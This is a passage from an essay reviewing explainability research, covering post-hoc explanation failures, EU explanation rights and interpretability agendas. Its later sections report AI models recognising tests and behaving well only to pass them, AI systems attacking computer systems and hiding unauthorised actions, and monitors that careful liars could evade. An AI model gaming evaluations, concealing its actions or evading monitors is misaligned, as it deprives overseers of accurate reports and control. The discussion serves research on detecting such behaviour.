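Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles built from these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles from the same concepts. All four did better on the second set. The concepts had no names, so the grandmasters had to learn from examples instead of definitions.

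This is direct evidence against the strong claim that people can't learn a superhuman system's concepts, but it is hard to judge how far the result extends. With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style of puzzle. Schut and colleagues had also discarded every concept that the weaker network couldn't learn, so the grandmasters never saw the ones they would most likely have failed to learn. The four were also among the best chess players in the world, and an explanation that only they can follow would be of little use to an ordinary club player. Even a grandmaster who learns to find AlphaZero's move may still be unable to say why it is good.

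## Whether explanations serve the people and laws that ask for them

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what a person wants to do with it. A grandmaster who has learned to find AlphaZero's move can play it even if he can't say why it is good, but someone writing a chess textbook would also need the reason. Similarly, an explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to a customer.

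### Finding a flaw nobody suspects

LIME showed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", and successes like this made post-hoc explanations popular for debugging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether such explanations also help an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. In their example, a hospital is about to use a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays partly by recognising a hospital tag on the image, and the engineer checking the model doesn't know it relies on the tag.

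The researchers built models with known flaws by altering the training images. In a set of hand X-rays, for instance, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty. For other models, they added stripes or blurred the background. To confirm the flaw, they added the tag to X-rays without one and counted how often the model switched its answer to "pre-puberty". They called a model flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every kind of alteration.

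When an X-ray carried the tag, saliency maps highlighted it for both the flawed model and the sound one. On a scale where 1 means the map marks only the tag, plain gradients scored 0.65 for the flawed model and 0.56 for the sound one. In a second task, identifying dog breeds, they scored 0.71 for the flawed model and 0.76 for the sound one, so the tag stood out more in the maps for the model that ignored it. An engineer relying on such a map could easily reject a sound model.

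The blurred background was harder to detect, and no saliency method revealed it reliably. TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples, missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but only when someone had defined them as concepts.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants that the model might rely on irrelevant signals and left the others unwarned. The median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

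| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed model. Explanations were of some use to the others, since unwarned participants rated the flawed model 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. But a 3 is noncommittal, and participants who saw training examples also gave the sound model a 3, so they may only have become more cautious. The ratings are also noisy, as warned participants who saw no explanations preferred the flawed model to the sound one.

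*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation when the flaw is unknown, and argues that some may detect it effectively. One of the tests it responds to was harsh, because Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown flaw by comparing the two models' maps only on images without the tag. An engineer browsing real X-rays would soon come across one with it. However, a measurable difference between a flawed model's explanations and a sound model's doesn't help much if the engineer has only one model and can't see the difference by eye.

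Adebayo and colleagues advise using these methods to confirm a suspicion, by applying them to images that contain the suspected signal. This is sound advice, but an engineer who already suspects the tag can test it better by pasting it onto other images and seeing whether the model's answers change. The researchers used this test themselves to establish which models were flawed.

### Advice that people accept too readily

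A doctor who gets advice from a model has to decide whether to follow it for a particular patient. An explanation helps her only if it makes wrong advice easier to recognise.

Suppose the model reads 100 scans and gets 80 right. Without explanations, the doctor corrects 12 of its 20 errors and wrongly overrules it on 4 of the scans it read correctly, so together they get 88 right. With persuasive explanations, she corrects only 6 errors and wrongly overrules it once, so they get 85 right. She agrees with the model on 93 scans instead of 84. She would probably report trusting the model more, even though three more patients get the wrong diagnosis.

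In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI. Participants judged the tone of reviews or answered law school admission test questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed with an AI.

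Those experiments mostly predate today's chatbots, whose explanations are longer and more fluent, but the newer evidence is similar. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations made volunteers much more confident but hardly any more accurate. An explanation should be more useful when checking it is easier than solving the problem. If a model attributes its diagnosis to a shadow on the left lung, the doctor can look for the shadow, but she has no way to check a list of 40 weighted measurements.

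### What a model of nature reveals about nature

Scientists often want to understand the system a model predicts rather than the model. They train a network on data about the brain or the climate, explain the network, and hope to learn how that system works. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this inference from the network to the system fails even if both the model and the explanation are perfect.

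In the chain f ← h* ← g*, f is the real phenomenon, h* is the model that approximates it, and g* is the explanation that approximates the model. A scientist checks that the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens in the world, and that the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison covers how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so making either check stricter can't show whether the model reaches its answers in the same way.

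An explanation can accurately describe how a model made a prediction without explaining the thing it predicted. For example, AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Beisbart notes that it has predicted more than 200 million structures, a high fraction of them very accurately. Its inputs include the sequences of related proteins, because parts of a protein that mutate together often touch when it folds. A faithful explanation of one of its predictions might therefore cite those patterns of mutation. But that wouldn't explain why the protein folds as it does, because folding is caused by forces between the protein's atoms, and the sequences of its relatives play no part in it.

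A circuit-level explanation wouldn't fix this, because it would only add detail about the network. Oh and Jin accept that scientists can rely on such a model for predictions, and that explaining it can suggest hypotheses. For example, mutation patterns are a reasonable clue to which parts of a protein touch, and biologists can check that in a laboratory. But the support for the hypothesis then comes from the laboratory or existing theory.

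The argument is strongest for models tested only on observational data. If a model also predicts the results of experiments that change one thing at a time, it has probably captured some of the causes, though two different mechanisms can still give the same results. Oh and Jin count such experiments as outside evidence, so they could accept this point and keep their conclusion.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

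A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She wanted to know why, partly because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company must do in practice.

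The Court answered in February 2025. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had once argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the Court held that the customer was entitled to one. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the case, sets out the main points:

- The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.
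- It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.
- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.
- If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the duty to explain also covers any discrepancy between the actual result of the profiling and the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer.

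The EU's AI Act adds a second right, in Article 86. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if an employee made the final decision, as long as she based it on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

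Article 86 probably has little practical effect before December 2027, although on a literal reading it already applies. Its original start date was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, on 27 July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it postpones most of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the postponement doesn't mention it. But the postponed chapter includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, a company can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

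Under the same amendments, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose operators must comply by August 2030. A bank that put a credit model into service in 2027 and did not significantly change its design might never have to explain its decisions under Article 86, and its customers would have to rely on the GDPR.

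### What the methods can supply

SHAP is already widespread in credit risk, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), and some institutions are experimenting with language models that explain the decisions of other models. Neither fits the Court's ruling well. The two banks that sent identical SHAP letters would have made different decisions if their applicant had run up a large debt, so the letters leave out how different data would have changed the result. A language model could write a clear, sensible letter that doesn't match how the bank's model reached its decision and so doesn't describe the principles "actually applied".

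A counterfactual explanation, such as "We would have approved you with a debt of 5,000 and the same income", fits better because it is short and a customer can understand it, though it reveals only a small part of the decision procedure.

In the abstract of a talk scheduled for December at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026), Ulrike von Luxburg argues that explanations must be reliable, not merely plausible, to satisfy legal requirements. Drawing on the informativeness theorem, which she worked on with Günther, she questions the legal use of most popular post-hoc methods for complex models, because these methods are informative only for functions that are already simple.

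Her proposed remedy is to add a concrete, valid interpretation to each explanation. The abstract gives no example, but a bank might state the range of incomes for which a debt score holds. The bank would have to show that the range is correct, which may be very hard for a large network. However, courts routinely accept evidence that is less certain than the theorem requires.

Guo and colleagues claim more broadly that current methods can't meet financial regulators' requirements for language models. They base this on six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. They call the current situation "regulatory compliance theater" and want either fundamental advances in interpretability or limits on where financial firms use these models. In the United States, where lenders must explain refusals, outstanding consumer credit exceeds $5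 trillion.

The evidence from Guo and colleagues is weaker than their conclusion. They cite the amount of computation that exact Shapley values require, the instability of LIME, and explanations from biased models that leave out the bias. These are real faults, but neither the Court's ruling nor the text of Article 86 requires a Shapley value for every token. Guo and colleagues would also have to show that a bank can't meet its duties by other means, such as rerunning the model with a different income. Their warning is most convincing for a bank that lets a language model make the decision and then sends the customer the model's own explanation.

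### Reasons that a customer can contest

One reply to this pessimism is that the law never required a full account of the computation. The lawyer Helbing notes in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a summary of the ruling, that even a complete description of every step would not be enough. The customer needs an explanation of her own case that lets her check whether the data were accurate and whether the company processed them lawfully, and a list of the millions of multiplications inside a network doesn't help her do that.

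*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly argues that an explanation is meaningful only if people can use it to recognise a violation of their rights and complain about it. BEUC wants the Court's standard to apply to Article 86 too, and asks the EU for guidelines that encourage companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. It also wants companies that refuse to explain a decision to have to give their reasons promptly.

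On this view, an explanation can be useful without describing how the model works. When the bank's agent misread an income of 45,000 as 4,500, a letter stating "We recorded your income as 4,500" would have let the customer correct the mistake. A list of the data a bank used would also reveal any data it had no right to use.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) doubts that post-hoc methods can support even this kind of challenge. He argues that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation made by a separate procedure, and that the model's reasoning remains inaccessible. He proposes that a language model extract the facts from, say, an application for benefits, and that a probabilistic model with readable rules decide eligibility. A claimant could then challenge a particular rule or fact. Leonelli presents this as a framework and says its main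 problems are unsolved, including how to translate ordinary language reliably into the probabilistic model's terms.

The objection is strong against LIME's fitted model, but not against a counterfactual, which the bank gets by running its own model. It also doesn't apply to a list of the data, since a customer who points out an error in the listed income is contesting the decision directly.

Discrimination is a harder case for the reply. Suppose a bank's language model marks down applicants from certain postcodes. An applicant can learn from her letter that the bank used her postcode, but to show that the bank was treating a group unfairly, she would need to know how the model treats many other people. A regulator or a consumer group could find out by changing the postcode on thousands of applications and comparing the results, but they would need the bank to give them access, which a right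 to individual explanations doesn't provide.

The reply also reduces only the amount of detail an explanation needs, and the explanation still has to be true. A bank with the points-based model can state its procedure and principles in two sentences. A bank that uses a language model can list the data it put in the prompt and report what happened when it changed them, but it can't state the principles the model applied, because nobody knows them. The Court said that explaining how different data would have changed the result "could" be appropriate, but it didn't decide whether that is enough when a company can offer nothing more.

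## Directions for explainability research

Some researchers think the right response to the limits of post-hoc explanation is to use models whose principles can be stated, at least for decisions that matter a great deal. For example, a bank that can't state the principles its language model applied to a decision could use such a model instead. Other researchers want to improve the explanations, but they disagree about where to start.

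### Using readable models instead

Cynthia Rudin argued for the first response in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She reasoned that if an explanation matched the model on every input, it could make the decisions itself and nobody would need the model. If it matches on only 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether her case is one of them. Günther and colleagues quote her warning that such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong".

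Like Leonelli's objection to post-hoc methods, this argument works best against LIME's fitted model and doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which come from the bank's own model.

Rudin argued that interpretable models are often about as accurate on tabular data as opaque ones, which people usually defend as more accurate. Her example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in the United States use to estimate a defendant's risk of another arrest. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 facts about a defendant, but three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as accurately. The Rashomon effect gives some reason to expect this. If a great many models fit the same data equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

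Her case is much weaker for text, because nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for frontier models. Steerling-8B, a later model, suggests that this was a little too pessimistic about cost, but only the last step of its computation is readable.

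This objection matters less for the decisions Rudin was writing about. A lender with 20 columns of data doesn't need a frontier language model to approve a loan. It may want one to extract the income from payslips, but it could leave the decision to a short rule, much as Leonelli proposes for benefits. The language model might still misread the payslip, but the customer can check an income figure far more easily than she can check a network. Confining the language model to facts that someone can check is harder for a task like diagnosing a patient from pages of free text. A hospital that followed Rudin's advice for such a task might have to do without the model.

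### Settling definitions before making methods

Rudin also co-wrote the position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which is mostly about models that can't be replaced with readable ones. They want researchers to settle what an explanation is for, and how to tell whether it succeeds, before inventing more ways to produce one, though they don't ask for a pause in developing methods. They mainly criticize methods that promise to help people do something, not research that studies networks for its own sake.

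One of their examples is a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. The map is faithful, but it doesn't help a radiologist who has already found the lesion and wants to know how dangerous it is and what to do next.

A review of 617 papers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and only 11% included a study with users. Fifty-six percent claimed to test faithfulness.

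The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. An error rate of about 12% hardly affects the conclusion that most papers propose methods, but it is larger than the 11% share for formal definitions. The true share could be close to zero or, if every error was a missed definition, about 23%, which would still make formal definitions uncommon. The figure for user studies is also limited because the review left out human-computer interaction conferences, where such studies are more common.

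In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, respondents could choose several answers to many of the questions.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Did not test faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
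| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Found the methods significantly helpful | 44.1% |
| Found them moderately helpful | 32.4% |

Of the 34 respondents, 26 found the methods helpful and 15 didn't know how to check an explanation, so at least seven were in both groups. Those seven may well have been right that the methods helped, because someone can follow an explanation to a bug and confirm the bug without judging the explanation, as happened with the word "Posting". But they may also have been like the volunteers in Hong and Roth's study, who became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

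The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities. With 34 respondents, a share of 44% has a margin of error of about 17 points. Moshkovitz and colleagues also point out that people who like explanations were probably more willing to answer, and they cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. Only three respondents wanted explanations for regulatory compliance, so the results are a poor guide to legal uses.

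The best objection to putting definitions first is that machine learning researchers have usually made things work before understanding them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because models kept getting more accurate on shared tests. They argue that explainability has no such signal, so new methods add to the confusion. That seems right about the field today, but it shows only that researchers need some measure of success, which they could get without a formal definition.

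An explanation can also meet a precise definition without making clear what the reader can safely infer from it. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactual explanations as a good example of precision, because the search for the smallest change that flips a decision has an exact goal. But the loan applicant who received two truthful counterfactuals, both of which met the definition, was still refused after doing half of what each suggested.

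### Stating what a reader may conclude

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024), a position paper from Ulrike von Luxburg's group, argues that researchers should state what their explanations do and don't allow users to conclude. It treats a post-hoc explanation as a statistic, because a SHAP score summarises a function much as an average summarises a list of numbers. Statistics students learn how to interpret a correlation along with its formula, but papers that introduce explanation algorithms often give only the algorithm.

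The theorems of Günther and colleagues suggest what such a statement could contain. An ordinary counterfactual is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function, but it becomes informative if the recipient also learns the model's score at that point and a limit L on how fast the score can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|

If the counterfactual scores m points above the pass mark, every input within a distance of m/L of it gets the same decision.

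The points-based loan model rejected an applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 10,000. The bank could write: "With a debt of 3,000 and the same income, you would have scored 54, and you need 50. At your income, each thousand of debt changes the score by at most 2 points." Since 54 is 4 points above the threshold, the debt could differ from 3,000 by up to 2,000 in either direction, so the applicant can conclude that any debt between 1,000 and 5,000 would have been acceptable. The bank can't offer a similar limit for all incomes, because her score would jump by 20 points when her income reached 40,000. It would have to say that the limit holds only below that income.

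For a large network, it is hard to find a limit that is both true and useful. If the best limit the bank can prove is 200 points per thousand, the same letter covers only debts within 20 of the 3,000 it mentions. A bank that can prove a tight limit probably has a fairly simple model already, and Rudin would ask why it doesn't use a readable one. A statistical statement would be easier to support. The bank could run its model on a thousand similar applicants with smaller debts and report how many it approved, but this would give the applicant only a probability of approval.

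Readers may also misunderstand a correct statement. P-values have had an exact definition for about a century, but trained scientists still misread them. Günther and colleagues leave open how much information a reader needs and how to present it.

### Judging methods by practical results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks practical tasks can give explainability research the measure of progress it lacks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a goal for future AI systems and then a "proxy task" that researchers can attempt on today's models and score objectively. It advises them to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and to develop new ones only when those fail.

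The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% on the company's usual tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

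The researchers partly repaired a broken test while understanding very little of the model's internals. The exact figure warrants some caution because subtracting a direction can have side effects, which DeepMind's team describes as a core difficulty of such work.

A good score on a proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only if it openly writes that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a test full of such models but miss one that lies more carefully.

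*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the more basic objection that methods for looking inside a model take extra work but compete with methods that don't, so the ones that survive are those that perform better, whether or not they produce any understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for, least of all within ten years. Another commenter replies that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, so pursuing those should be the default.

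DeepMind's team has a partial answer: a task can be about understanding the model. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal had to find it. Another task could be to predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from deceiving people, then test that change. Such tasks reward people for understanding the model, but only on the kinds of problem that test designers have thought of.

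### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic moved in the same direction a year later. Its interpretability team had long aimed to break a model down into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact to produce the model's behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

He gives reasons that had become much more pressing over the year. One is that models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time, and interpretability researchers are the obvious people to ask.

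A tool from earlier in the year shows what the new priorities favour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, V, turns a list of internal activity h into a written description, and the other, R, tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make

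‖h − R(V(h))‖²

as small as possible. A description that leaves out something important should make the activity harder to rebuild.

In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team confirmed its case studies with other methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

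The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true. Because the two copies learn together, they could in principle settle on phrases that R decodes correctly but a human reader misunderstands. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which part of the description, and that V can describe thoughts the model never had. An investigator can still use the descriptions as leads, but a monitor that has to decide by itself whether to stop a model can't rely on them. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activity.

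### The case for full understanding

Neither laboratory calls the older goal worthless. DeepMind's team describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and accepts that it might work with more time. The team is pessimistic because superposition mixes concepts together, sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and agents take many steps and use outside tools. Also, when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment may not show what the first part was doing. Podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

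Cammarata disputes the point about superposition. He trained versions of his improved image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller ones saved space by using coarser concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car, rather than by mixing unrelated things together. He reports similar results in language models with up to trillions of weights. If he is right, many researchers gave up on studying neurons directly because they had misread the early evidence.

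His results don't remove the other obstacles. A network with readable neurons can still compensate for a missing part, and a long task still has many steps. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also notes that outsiders can't tell whether the findings hold for the laboratories' own models, whose designs are secret.

The best reason to continue this research is that practical tests cover only the dangers people think of. Early researchers in reverse-engineering hoped to anticipate safety problems in models that nobody had built yet, and a complete account of a network would be the surest way to do so. But a partial account doesn't provide proportional assurance. If researchers can explain 90% of a model, an unforeseen danger may still be in the other 10%.

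The ambitious programme still attracts people and money. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 100 to 200 full-time researchers were working on reverse engineering and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. Both figures are rough, and at least one researcher appears on both lists. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire in 2026, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

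### Where the programmes conflict and combine

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who will use the explanation. Researchers at Anthropic can use a tool that is often wrong because they check its leads in other ways, whereas a loan applicant has only the letter explaining the decision and usually cannot check it. Günther and colleagues warn about uses like the loan letter, so they and DeepMind's team could both be right. A method's success in a laboratory therefore does not justify using its output in such a letter.

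The conflict over what counts as progress is harder to resolve. DeepMind's team wants to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by how much it helps with tasks. Its critics think this standard will end the research before it can produce results. Both sides also draw on the same fairly small group of researchers, so work on one programme partly reduces the time available for the other.

Definitions and practical tests combine more easily. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers treat each automatic score as a hypothesis and check whether it predicts how well people do a particular task with the explanation. For loan letters, researchers could measure whether explanations with higher faithfulness scores better help applicants predict the result of their next application. If the explanations don't help more, the score isn't useful for choosing letters, however exact its definition.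 The same experiment could include the random-network controls from the dead-salmon argument, to test whether an explanation of the real model helps more than an explanation of a random one.

Work on internal mechanisms can also correct the conclusions drawn from a practical test. Developers sometimes train a model further to make it forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then check that it does worse on questions about the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in such models before and after this training. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, although the falling scores alone would have suggested that the methods worked. Neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, so a team that judged them by that task alone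 might have stopped studying them before finding the hidden knowledge.
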